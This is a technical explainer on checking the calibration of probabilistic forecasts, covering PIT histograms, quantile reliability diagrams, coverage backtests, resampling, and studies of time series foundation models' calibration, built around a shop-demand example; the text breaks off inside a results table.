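The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below y. Thursday's demand of 112 lies 40% of the way from the median of 100 to the 90% quantile of 130, so its PIT value under linear interpolation is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.66.

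For a smooth forecast distribution, demand is at or below the τ-quantile exactly when the PIT value is at or below τ. So if coverage is right at every level, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues suggest using 10 or 20 bars. With 20, the middle 18 contain the outcomes inside the central 90% interval, so the histogram also shows interval coverage. A model with nine quantiles from 10% to 90% needs no interpolation for a ten-bar histogram, because the quantiles divide the possible outcomes into ten bins.

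The table shows the share of PIT values in each fifth of the range for the same forecasts as before.

| Forecast | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Flat |
| Biased (too low) | 9% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 37% | Slope |
| Overconfident | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | U |
| Underconfident | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | Hump |

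Forecasts with the right spread can also produce a U shape. Suppose the shop's forecasts have the right spread but are 20 units too high on half the days and 20 too low on the rest. The five shares are then 30%, 14%, 12%, 14% and 30%. Widening the intervals would improve the histogram, but it is better to find out on which days the forecasts are too high and on which they are too low.

The histogram can also reveal errors that the coverage of a single interval does not. In the wind-speed test by Gneiting and colleagues, the autoregressive model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its histogram had a hump and its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

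If demand comes in whole units, F jumps at each possible value and many PIT values are identical. For the spare part, every day without a sale would have a PIT value of 0.79. The usual solution is to draw a random number between the bottom and the top of the jump, here between 0 and 0.79. When a forecast consists of sampled trajectories, meteorologists instead use the outcome's rank among the sampled values. With 100 trajectories there are 101 possible ranks, and all should be equally common.

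The order of the PIT values matters too. If one-step forecasts are correct and use the whole history of the series, their PIT values are independent of one another. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that for forecasts h steps ahead, values fewer than h steps apart may be dependent because their errors come partly from the same unexpected changes. In the wind test, the forecasts were two hours ahead, so only PIT values from neighbouring hours should have been dependent. The autoregressive model's values showed dependence up to five hours apart. Gneiting and colleagues took this as a sign that the wind's volatility was changing faster than the model allowed for.

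### Quantile reliability diagrams

Coverage can be right on average while high forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low. A quantile reliability diagram shows this by plotting each forecast of the τ-quantile against its recalibrated value, which is the τ-quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of that size. Both axes are in units of demand. Where points lie on the diagonal, the shop can use the forecast without adjusting it.

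Gneiting and Resin estimate the recalibrated values by isotonic regression, the merging method used above to split the score. Here it is for six forecasts of the median:

| Forecast median | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 93 | 91 | 104 | 101 | 112 | 118 |
| Recalibrated median | 91 | 91 | 101 | 101 | 112 | 118 |

The first two outcomes, 93 and 91, are out of order, so the method merges them and uses their median. By the convention for quantiles of a list, that is the smaller value, 91. The method merges 104 and 101 in the same way. The last two outcomes are already in order.

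Demand was at or below the forecast on three of the six days, so coverage is 50%. But the three lowest forecasts were all too low and the three highest were all too high. In the diagram, the points rise from 91 to 118 while the forecasts rise from 80 to 130, so the line is flatter than the diagonal. A flat line would mean that the forecasts gave no information about which days would be busier.

The pattern is different if mean demand varies from day to day and the three faulty forecasts keep making the same errors around it. The biased forecast's points then lie 10 units above the diagonal at every quantile level. The overconfident forecast's points lie about 13 units above the diagonal at the 90% level and about 13 units below it at the 10% level. The underconfident forecast's points lie about 26 units below the diagonal at the 90% level and about 26 units above it at the 10% level.

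The diagram adds little to a coverage count when errors are constant in this way. Gneiting and Resin prove that a quantile with the right overall coverage also has the right coverage at every forecast value if the forecast errors are independent of the forecast value. The diagram is useful when errors change with the forecast, as they do in the six-day example.

They recommend first checking the PIT values and whether the average forecast distribution matches the distribution of outcomes. A forecast that clearly fails these simpler checks will generally fail the stricter ones too, so the shop can fix the obvious error first. If the forecast passes, the next step is the reliability diagrams. Isotonic regression never lets the recalibrated values fall, so the fitted line in these diagrams is flat wherever the true relation slopes downwards.

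### A flat histogram does not prove a forecast ideal

Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. All four produce PIT histograms that look flat, although only one issues the true distribution. Coverage for Hamill's forecaster is off by at most 0.32 percentage points at any level, and coverage for the other three is exactly right.

Comparing the average forecast distribution with the outcomes distinguishes some of these forecasters. Over all rounds, the outcomes have a variance of 2. The average of all the distributions that the unfocused forecaster issues has a variance of 2.5, and the average for Hamill's forecaster has a variance of 2.4. Overall, both forecasters therefore predict more spread than the outcomes show.

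The unfocused forecaster also fails the quantile reliability check. When it shifts half of its distribution up, its 90% quantile is 1.94 above μ, the number that represents everything knowable in advance. When it shifts half down, the quantile is 0.94 above μ. These quantiles cover 97.4% and 82.6% of outcomes, for an average of 90%. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell which way it was shifted, but a high quantile is more likely to come from an upward shift. A forecast quantile of 2.44 therefore covers 93% of outcomes, and one of 0.44 covers 87%. Hamill's forecaster fails in a similar way.

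| Forecaster | PIT histogram | Average forecast matches outcomes | Passes quantile reliability check | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Flat | Yes | Yes | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | Almost flat | No | No | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | Flat | No | No | 0.63 |
| Climatological | Flat | Yes | Yes | 0.78 |

The climatological forecaster passes every calibration check but has the worst score. It issues the same distribution every time, so its reliability diagram has a single point at each level, on the diagonal.

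### What averages hide

Suppose the shop's 90% quantile covers 98% of outcomes at lead 1 and 82% at lead 2. Coverage pooled across the two leads is 90%, but each lead is off by 8 points. The shop holds too much stock when it orders one day ahead, and it runs out on 18% of days instead of 10% when it orders two days ahead.

Real forecasts can have much larger coverage errors that cancel when pooled. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* examines Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Pooled over 48 lead times, observed coverage differed from the stated levels by less than 1 percentage point on average. But the error depended on the hour of the day being forecast and reached 38 points at some lead times. For a traffic manager interested in one particular hour, errors at other hours would not offset the error at that hour.

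Errors can also cancel over time. *Local Matters* (2026) argues that average coverage is a loose requirement for time series, particularly over a long test period. If a 90% quantile covers 99% of outcomes in a quiet first half of the year and 81% in a volatile second half, its coverage averages 90% over the year, so it passes the check. Plotting coverage by month would reveal the change, though monthly coverage will also vary by chance because each month has few outcomes.

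Misses can also be concentrated in a few forecasts. Suppose the shop issues 90% intervals for 100 separate weeks, and 70 of the 700 days fall outside them. The misses could be single days in 70 different weeks or every day of ten weeks. The second pattern does not by itself prove miscalibration, since a correct forecast can miss whole weeks if errors on different days are correlated. But a forecast can miss a whole week only if it misses the first day, so calibrated 90% intervals miss every day in at most 10% of weeks in the long run.

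*Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) reports that the 95% intervals of DeepNPTS, a neural forecasting model, contained only 66% of outcomes on average. In the worst tenth of forecasts, the intervals missed the outcome at every lead. Calibrated 95% intervals would miss at every lead in at most 5% of forecasts, so dependence between leads can't fully explain these misses.

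### Three calibration errors

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the November 2026 study of 14 models, defines a series of calibration errors, each of which lets positive and negative deviations cancel less than the one before. Let e(h, τ) be the coverage of the τ-quantile at lead h minus τ, so it is positive when coverage is too high.

- Pooled error: average e(h, τ) over the leads, take the absolute value, then average over the quantile levels.
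- Lead-by-lead error: take the absolute value of e(h, τ) at each lead and level, then average over both.
- Quantile-conditioned error: at each lead and level, group the forecasts by the predicted value of the quantile. Take the absolute coverage error in each group, average over the groups in proportion to their size, then average over leads and levels.

You can see the difference by splitting the shop's forecasts at each lead into a low half and a high half by their predicted 90% quantile.

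| | Coverage, low forecasts | Coverage, high forecasts | Coverage, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Lead 2 | 70% | 94% | 82% |

The pooled error is |8 − 8|/2 = 0. The lead-by-lead error is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 points. The group errors are 6 and 10 points at lead 1, which average 8, and 20 and 4 points at lead 2, which average 12. The quantile-conditioned error is therefore (8 + 12)/2 = 10 points.

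Each error is at least as large as the one before because the absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values. The two are equal when all the errors have the same sign. Conditioning did not increase the error at lead 1, where coverage was too high in both groups. It increased the error by 4 points at lead 2, where coverage was too low in one group and too high in the other.

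The study calls the difference between the pooled and lead-by-lead errors the horizon gap, which is 8 points here. It calls the difference between the lead-by-lead and quantile-conditioned errors the conditioning gap, which is 2 points here. A large horizon gap is a reason to examine each lead separately, and a large conditioning gap is a reason to examine high and low forecasts separately. Estimates of both gaps are usually positive even for a calibrated forecast, because of sampling error.

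Moirai-Small's hourly forecasts of air pollution show why it matters to check calibration conditional on the predicted quantile. The pooled error was 1.5 points, the lead-by-lead error 3.2 and the quantile-conditioned error 7.1. Only 2% of outcomes fell below the predicted 10% quantile when that quantile was in the lowest fifth of its range, compared with 26% when it was in the highest fifth. The model's predicted peaks were often too high, which would matter to anyone who issues pollution warnings.

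With real data, few forecasts have the same value, so the study estimates the conditional coverage by isotonic regression, this time fitted to whether each outcome was covered rather than to the outcome itself. The result is in percentage points, so it is comparable between products that sell 10 and 1,000 units a day, whereas the miscalibration part of a pinball loss is in units of demand. The method assumes that coverage never falls as the predicted quantile rises. This suits forecasts that are too extreme, which cover too often when they are high and too rarely when they are low.

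A fit of coverage against the forecast that cannot slope downwards can entirely miss a pattern in which coverage falls as the forecast rises. Suppose a model's median covers 100% of outcomes when the forecast is low and 0% when it is high, and the two groups are the same size. Coverage should be 50% in each group, so the true quantile-conditioned error is 50 points. The fit merges the two groups at 50% coverage and gives an error of zero.

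Similar names can also refer to different measures. Chung and Rumack use "quantile calibration error" for the average distance between stated and observed coverage, without grouping by predicted value. The November 2026 study uses almost the same name for its quantile-conditioned measure, so two papers can report very different figures for the same forecasts.

Quantile forecasts can have the wrong coverage on some kinds of days even when their true quantile-conditioned error is zero. In the earlier example, a 90% quantile covered too many weekdays and too few weekend days. If the shop forecast 130 every day, the quantile-conditioned error would miss this problem, because all the forecasts would be in one group with the right overall coverage.

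### Measuring width and the direction of error

The simplest measure of sharpness is the average width of an interval, such as the distance between the forecast 10% and 90% quantiles. This width is in units of demand, so Adler and colleagues divide it by the distance between the same two quantiles of the observed values. If demand is below 70 on 10% of days and above 140 on another 10%, the observed distance is 70. The shop's interval from 80 to 130 then has a scaled width of 50/70, or 0.71.

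A forecast that always gave the long-run quantiles of the series would have a scaled width of about 1. ARIMA's scaled width on glucose readings was 1.97, so its intervals were almost twice as wide as the spread of the readings.

Interval widths can vary a lot around the same average, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots, which show whether a method produces intervals of similar width or a mixture of very narrow and very wide ones. Widths normally grow with lead time, so the shop should compare them separately for each lead time.

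Adler and colleagues measure the direction of miscalibration with the centred calibration error, which is the average shortfall in coverage over the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive value suggests overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

| Forecast | Average gap, nine quantile levels | Centred calibration error | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 51 |
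| Biased | 15.1 points | +4.4 points | 51 |
| Overconfident | 9.9 points | +22.2 points | 26 |
| Underconfident | 11.0 points | −24.8 points | 103 |

The biased forecast has the largest average gap but a centred error close to zero. From that small positive error alone, a reader would infer slight overconfidence, even though the spread is exactly right. Counting the misses on each side shows the bias, with 22% of outcomes above the 80% interval and only 4% below it. Errors on different intervals can also cancel. If the 20% interval covers 30% of outcomes, the 80% interval covers 70%, and the other two have correct coverage, the centred error is zero.

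### Reading width and coverage together

Low coverage with narrow intervals usually means the forecast is overconfident, while high coverage with wide intervals usually means it is underconfident. Low coverage with wide intervals suggests the forecast is centered too high or too low. If the underconfident forecast were also 60 units too low, its 80% interval would be twice as wide as necessary and still contain only 33% of outcomes, so widening it further would be a poor remedy.

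Widths are comparable only when the forecasts have similar calibration. The overconfident forecast is twice as sharp as the correct one only because it misstates the probabilities. If two forecasts have about the right coverage at each lead time and in the groups that matter, the narrower one is more useful.

The wind-speed test shows how a small difference in coverage can reverse a comparison of sharpness. The naive method's 50% intervals averaged 2.63 metres per second wide and contained 50.9% of outcomes, while the autoregressive model's averaged 2.74 and contained 55.6%. If errors are roughly normal, shrinking both sets of intervals until they contain 50% of outcomes gives widths of about 2.6 for the naive method and 2.4 for the autoregressive model. This adjustment makes the autoregressive model sharper, as it already was for 90% intervals.

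This adjustment is rough because it assumes a shape for the errors and uses the test outcomes to correct the forecasts. A proper score such as the CRPS doesn't need the adjustment, because it penalises both width and misses. The CRPS was 1.20 metres per second for the naive method, 1.12 for the autoregressive model and 0.97 for the method that also used data from nearby weather towers. The last method also had the narrowest 50% intervals, with coverage of 51.2%.

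## Judging whether a coverage gap is real

The shop's 90% quantile covered 84 of 100 outcomes, but even a correct quantile would rarely cover exactly 90 of 100. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how the shop collected the forecasts and how closely related they are.

### Rolling-origin testing

To test a method on past data, the shop picks a past evening as the forecast origin, fits the model to the records up to that evening, forecasts the next seven days and compares the quantiles with what customers bought. Then it moves the origin forward one day and repeats. Forecasters call this rolling-origin testing, and banks call it backtesting.

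The same limit applies to the features. If temperature is one of them, the test must use the forecast issued that evening, because using the temperature recorded later would make the model look better than it is.

Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, distinguish three ways of fitting the model as the forecast origin moves. An expanding window uses all earlier records, a rolling window uses only the latest ones, such as the past year's, and a fixed scheme fits the model once and keeps it. A rolling window adapts faster when demand changes but gives noisier estimates.

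The test period also has to be separate from the periods used for fitting and tuning. With three years of records, the shop could fit on the first two years, choose settings such as the number of neighbours on the next six months, and test on the last six. Suppose it instead tried 20 settings on the test period, each with a true coverage of 86%. If their results over 100 forecasts were independent, at least one setting would almost certainly show coverage between 89% and 91% by luck.

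### Eighty-four out of 100

Start with the simplest case, in which the 100 outcomes are independent and the forecast is correct. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of coverage is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is two standard errors, which a normal approximation puts just beyond the usual 5% threshold.

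Paul Kupiec's 1995 test, which banks use to check their loss forecasts, gives a slightly different answer. It compares how likely the results are at the stated miss rate with how likely they are at the observed one. With m misses in n forecasts, the statistic is

LR = 2 · [m · ln(m / (n(1 − τ))) + (n − m) · ln((n − m) / (nτ))].

For 16 misses in 100 forecasts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × (16 ln 1.6 + 84 ln 0.933) = 3.45. In large samples, a correct forecast gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the shop's forecast narrowly passes. It also passes an exact binomial test, since a correct forecast's coverage would be off by 6 points or more 6.4% of the time.

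Whether the result passes or fails Kupiec's test is weak evidence about the true coverage. With 100 forecasts, the test passes any observed coverage from 84% to 95%. If the true coverage were 84%, the shop would run out on 16% of days instead of 10%, but the test would detect the problem only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 220 independent forecasts.

More information per forecast also helps. Before 2013, US banks reported to regulators only the days on which losses exceeded the 99% quantile, which a correct model produces two or three times a year. They now report the probability integral transform of every day's result. In *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, Gordy and McNeil (2019) explain that counting misses is enough if the regulator cares about only one level, but that tests using a range of levels around it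 can be more powerful. If the shop also has 80% and 95% quantiles, it could test them along with the 90% one.

### Misses that cluster

Ten misses in 100 days is the right total for a 90% quantile, but ten misses in a row would be a disaster for the shop. They would also suggest that the model was slow to notice a change in demand. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen proposed three tests for one-step forecasts, which Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, restate:

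- **Unconditional coverage:** the overall miss rate equals the stated one. This is Kupiec's test.
- **Independence:** a miss is as likely after a miss as after a hit.
- **Conditional coverage:** both miss rates equal the stated one.

The independence test uses another likelihood ratio, again with a threshold of 3.84. The conditional coverage statistic is the sum of the other two, with a threshold of 5.99. The table shows independence test results for three patterns of ten misses in 100 days.

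| Pattern | Miss rate after a hit | Miss rate after a miss | Independence statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three misses directly follow another | 8% | 30% | 3.56 |
| Four misses directly follow another | 7% | 40% | 7.40 |
| Misses on alternate days within 19 days | 11% | 0% | 2.25 |

In the top row, the forecast passes even though a miss is almost four times as likely after a miss as after a hit. The bottom row is worse because the test detects no clustering even though all ten misses fall within three weeks. The test misses this because it compares each day only with the day before.

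Christoffersen and Pelletier's alternative test uses the number of days between misses. If misses are independent with probability 10%, the average wait is ten days and the chance of a miss doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Clustering produces too many short waits and too many long ones. The test fits a Weibull distribution to the waits, which lets the chance of a miss rise or fall with the time since the last one, and checks whether that chance is constant. For the alternate-day pattern in the middle of the 100 days, the statistic is about 6, above the same threshold of 3.84.

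The tests were compared on simulated stock returns whose volatility changes over time. The forecast was the 5% quantile of the previous 500 days' returns, which reacts slowly to changes in volatility, so its misses cluster. The table shows how often each test detected the clustering at the 5% significance level.

| Days in the test | Christoffersen's independence test | Weibull duration test |
|---|---|---|
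| 500 | 30% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 77% |
| 1,500 | 64% | 90% |

Even the better test missed the fault more than half the time with two years of trading days.

Another option is to count misses in blocks. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, split the record into blocks of, say, 25 days and test whether the counts follow a binomial distribution. At a 90% level, a 25-day block should average 2.5 misses, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a block with ten misses stands out regardless of the order in which they occur. In a similar simulation with 500 days and blocks of 100, their test detected the fault 62% of the time, compared with 33% for Christoffersen's conditional coverage test.

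Small samples also make the usual thresholds unreliable. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that, with a 1% miss rate and 250 days, the conditional coverage test rejected correct forecasts only 1.1% of the time instead of 5%. About 8% of samples had no misses, so the statistic could not be computed. Christoffersen and Pelletier replace the usual thresholds with simulation. They generate thousands of independent hit-and-miss sequences with the stated miss rate, compute the statistic for each, and see where the statistic from the real data ranks among them.

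Misses often cluster in practice. Gordy and McNeil cite a study of five large US banks that covers 2001 to 2014. In the calm years, the banks' loss forecasts were too cautious. During the crisis of 2007 to 2009, all five banks had too many misses, and tests rejected independence of the misses for four.

### Testing with regressions

A regression can show what the misses depend on. Dumitrescu and colleagues mention that Clements and Taylor used a logistic regression with periodic indicators for this. For the shop, day-of-week indicators could reveal the difference in coverage between weekdays and weekends described earlier.

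Fosten and colleagues instead run a quantile regression of outcomes on forecasts, like the straight-line recalibration used to split the score. For a calibrated forecast, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. They test this at all leads and quantile levels together, which avoids the false alarms from running 21 separate tests for three levels and seven leads. They can also add other variables, and a nonzero coefficient on one of them means the forecast left out useful information.

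The test rejected calibration for a standard volatility model's forecasts of the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles of US stock returns, one to ten trading days ahead. Miscalibration was worse at longer horizons and more extreme quantiles. The forecasts understated risk in calm periods and overstated it in turbulent ones.

However, a test that fits a straight line can miss some faults. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, distorted correct forecasts so that the best-fitting line stayed close to the diagonal. For a 70% quantile, the regression test had almost no power to detect the distortion.

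His own test sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and keeps a running total, adding 1 − τ for each hit and subtracting τ for each miss. If the forecast is calibrated, the total moves around zero like a random walk. Suppose the shop had 12 misses in 100 forecasts, all among the 50 lowest. Overall coverage is 88%, close to the 90% target, but the total after the 50 lowest forecasts is 38 × 0.1 − 12 × 0.9 = −7. Dividing by √(nτ(1 − τ)), which is 3, puts it 2.33 from zero, beyond the 5% threshold of 2.24.

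The regression test is still the better choice when a line describes the error well. In one of Bröcker's experiments, with yes-or-no events, it had more power than his own test.

### Overlapping forecasts and related series

So far we have assumed that the 100 outcomes are independent. But the shop's 84% was for lead 3, where some of the same unexpected events affect the errors of forecasts issued on neighbouring evenings.

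In the earlier example, demand changes by a random amount each day. The error of an ideal forecast issued on Monday for Thursday is the sum of three daily changes, and the forecast issued on Tuesday for Friday shares two of them. Errors from forecasts issued one day apart therefore have a correlation of 2/3, and errors from forecasts issued two days apart have a correlation of 1/3. If the changes are normally distributed, the ideal 90% quantile forecast misses 44% of the time on the day after a miss and 23% of the time two days after. Given enough data, Christoffersen's independence test would usually reject this forecast even though it is ideal.

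The overlap also makes the coverage estimate less certain. The standard error over 100 days rises from 3.0 to 4.3 points, so the 100 forecasts give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The shop's gap of 6 points is then 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a fault.

To avoid the overlap without discarding any forecasts, Bröcker suggests splitting a lead-3 record into three series (forecasts 1, 4, 7, ...; 2, 5, 8, ...; and 3, 6, 9, ...) and applying his one-step test to each. Three tests give three chances of a false alarm, so each uses a significance level of 1.67% instead of 5%. This makes the procedure cautious, and each test has only 33 or 34 forecasts.

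Related series cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop forecasts 50 products for 100 days at lead 1, and misses for any two products on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 5,000 forecasts carry about as much information as 850 independent ones, so the standard error is 1.0 point instead of 0.4. Each added product helps less, and with this correlation even a million products would give no more information than ten independent forecasts a day.

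### Resampling blocks and whole series

The shop doesn't need to know these correlations, because it can estimate their effect by resampling. In the moving block bootstrap, which Fosten and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Pick a starting day at random and copy that day and the next nine, keeping each forecast with its outcome.
2. Repeat until the copies add up to 100 days.
3. Compute coverage on this artificial record.
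4. Do this 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the 1,000 coverages as the standard error.

Copying single days would destroy the dependence between neighbouring days and give a standard error of about 3 points in the lead-3 example. Blocks of ten days give about 4, close to the correct 4.3. Blocks need to be clearly longer than the overlap, but if they are very long, there are too few different blocks to draw from. Fosten and colleagues found that blocks of four worked well with hundreds of monthly observations and blocks of ten with thousands of daily ones, and that the exact length made little difference. To test several leads and quantile levels together, the shop copies all the forecasts for a day at once.

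With many series, a forecaster can resample whole series instead, drawing 50 products at random with replacement from the original 50. This preserves dependence within each product's history, including the overlap between leads. But it treats products as independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if a holiday threw off the forecasts for all of them. In that case, the shop would do better to resample blocks of dates and keep all 50 products together.

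### Repeated checks

A team that monitors its forecasts will want to test them more than once. If it tests all the results so far after each of ten equal batches, at the 5% level each time, a perfectly calibrated forecast will fail at least once about 19% of the time.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value is like the return on a bet against calibration, and it averages at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated. The shop could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the true miss rate is 16%. Each miss then multiplies the stake by 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, and each hit multiplies it by 0.84/0.90 = 0.933. For a calibrated one-step forecast with a miss rate of 10%, the average factor is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The shop can therefore check the stake every day and stop whenever it likes.

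After 84 hits and 16 misses, the stake is 5.6, well short of 20. The shop needs more evidence to raise the alarm because it can check at any time, and overlap increases the amount needed. At lead 3, the shop would keep three stakes, record the highest value each has reached, and raise the alarm when the average of those three highs reached about 60.

The paper applied e-values to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failures came in episodes. Models that forecast several economic series jointly were overconfident, notably in the United States during the 2008 financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed these episodes.

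### Noise in averaged calibration errors

Many studies report average absolute gaps, which are never zero in practice because chance errors in either direction count as positive. With 100 independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated 90% quantile has an expected absolute gap of about 2.4 points. The expected gap is larger near the median, and its average over the nine levels from 10% to 90% is about 3.4 points. Halving these expected gaps takes four times as many forecasts.

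The same noise inflates the differences between calibration errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts at each of seven leads, all independent. The lead-by-lead error is about 3.4 points on average, but the pooled error is only 1.3 because it uses all 700 forecasts. The difference, called the horizon gap, is 2.1 points even though true coverage is correct at every lead.

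*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) uses resampling to estimate how large its two gaps would be from noise alone. For the horizon gap, it resamples whole series and shifts the coverage at each lead so that all leads have the same true coverage, which means any horizon gap left in the resampled data is noise.

For the conditioning gap, the study shuffles the records of hits and misses between series but leaves the predicted quantiles in place. This removes only the link between coverage and the predicted value, since each lead keeps its overall coverage and each record keeps its pattern over time and across leads. The study repeats the shuffle 999 times, subtracts the average shuffled gap from the observed gap, and checks how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

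The correction matters most for small datasets. The table groups model-dataset pairs by number of forecast windows, where each window is one forecast of the whole horizon.

| Forecast windows | Observed conditioning gap | Expected from noise | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 6.3 points | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 50–199 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 200–499 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 500–999 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
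| 1,000 or more | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Without the correction, the smallest datasets would appear to have by far the worst problem. With it, the largest ones do.

The study checked both tests on simulated data with 40 independent series, ten windows per series and 24 leads. When forecasts were calibrated, the tests raised false alarms 4% to 8% of the time, against an intended 5%. They almost always detected the fault they were designed for, except when errors at neighbouring leads had a correlation of 0.9. In that case, the test for the conditioning gap found a real problem only 48% of the time, because 24 leads that move together contain little more information than a few.

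Both tests compare series with one another, so they can't be used on a dataset with only one. The bootstrap for the horizon gap also assumes that the series are independent. If one heatwave affected every series in an electricity dataset, the test could wrongly show a lasting difference between leads. The study corrects only the gaps for noise, not the pooled or lead-by-lead errors, so a pooled error of 2 or 3 points on a small dataset may be due to chance.

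## How well calibrated current forecasting models are

Two studies have measured the calibration of time series foundation models across many datasets. Adler and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models tend to be well calibrated, while in November 2026 *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* described miscalibration as widespread. But both studies tested the same versions of Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, and both found that each model's stated probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points.

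An average gap of 5 points can mean that intervals miss far more outcomes than they should. Suppose demand is normal and the shop's median forecast is right, but all its intervals are 27% too narrow. The gap averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90% is then 5 points, but the 80% interval contains only 65% of outcomes. A shop that stocks up to the 90% quantile runs out on almost 18% of days instead of 10%. If the spread is right but every quantile is slightly too low, the same average gap means the shop runs out on only 13% of days.

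### Five foundation models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues ran Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong without training them on the test series. Each model forecast the next 64 steps, usually from the latest 512 values, at successive points in each series. For the two baselines, they trained N-BEATS on roughly the first 700 values of each series and refitted ARIMA before every forecast. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

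| Data | Series | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 239 | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 70 | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose, every five minutes | 16 | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 6 | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 5 | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 83 | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

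On every dataset except patents, the foundation models' gaps were mostly near or below 5 points, and no single model was best throughout. Calibration generally got worse further into the future, but for reviews, sales and crime the gap was still around 5 points or less 64 steps ahead. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had seen the shop sales data in pretraining, but this doesn't seem to have helped their calibration, since they had the two largest gaps of the five models on that dataset.

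The models were also not consistently overconfident or underconfident. On the five datasets other than patents, the average coverage of their central intervals was within about 6 percentage points of the nominal level, except for YingLong's on heart rate, which was 10.5 points too low. On the same datasets, average coverage was 4 to 24 points too high for N-BEATS and 26 to 41 points too high for ARIMA.

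ARIMA's figures may be unreliable. As a control, Adler and colleagues tested the models on independent normal noise, which ARIMA can in principle forecast perfectly. Its intervals were twice as wide as the spread of the noise and covered 24.4 points too much, almost the same as the earlier underconfident forecast with twice the correct spread. The way the test fitted ARIMA or computed its quantiles may have doubled the spread. If so, we can't learn much about ARIMA as a method from the comparison. The foundation models' gaps on this noise were between 0.4 and 1.2 points, so their good results don't depend on the weak baseline.

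Patents were difficult for every model. Each forecast covers 64 months, more than five years, so only two fit in the 2004 to 2014 test period without overlapping. The 83 series also come from the same economy, so they may all have departed from their trends together. Chronos-Bolt's intervals covered only 2.8 points too little on average, but its gap was 17.6 points. This suggests that the gap came more from quantiles that were all too high or all too low than from intervals that were too narrow.

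### Which form of output is best calibrated

All five of these models output quantiles directly. Adler and colleagues tested whether another form of output would do better by keeping each pretrained network fixed and training new output layers on a separate collection of series. These layers produced a normal distribution, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of four types of distribution. As a control, they also retrained the quantile layer, which forecast as well as the original.

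The quantile, Student's t and mixture outputs had very similar calibration errors on all the datasets. The normal output was consistently underconfident and usually had a larger error. The problem seems to be the fixed shape of a single normal curve, because mixtures of five normal distributions did about as well as the other flexible outputs.

An example shows how that shape can cause underconfidence. Suppose the shop's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 on nine days out of ten and 50 on the tenth, and the model can't predict which kind of day is coming. The best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of 18.4. Its 50% interval covers 73% of outcomes and its 80% interval covers 92%, because the occasional large errors widen the whole distribution. But its 98% interval covers only 96%. The forecast is underconfident in the middle and overconfident in the far tails,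 and a test that stops at the 10% and 90% quantiles would detect only the underconfidence.

### Fourteen models on 55 dataset configurations

The November 2026 study tested 14 foundation models on 55 configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Each configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency, and together they cover energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. The table gives the three calibration errors defined earlier, in percentage points, for eight of the models and for the average of all 14.

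| Model | Pooled error | Lead-by-lead error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
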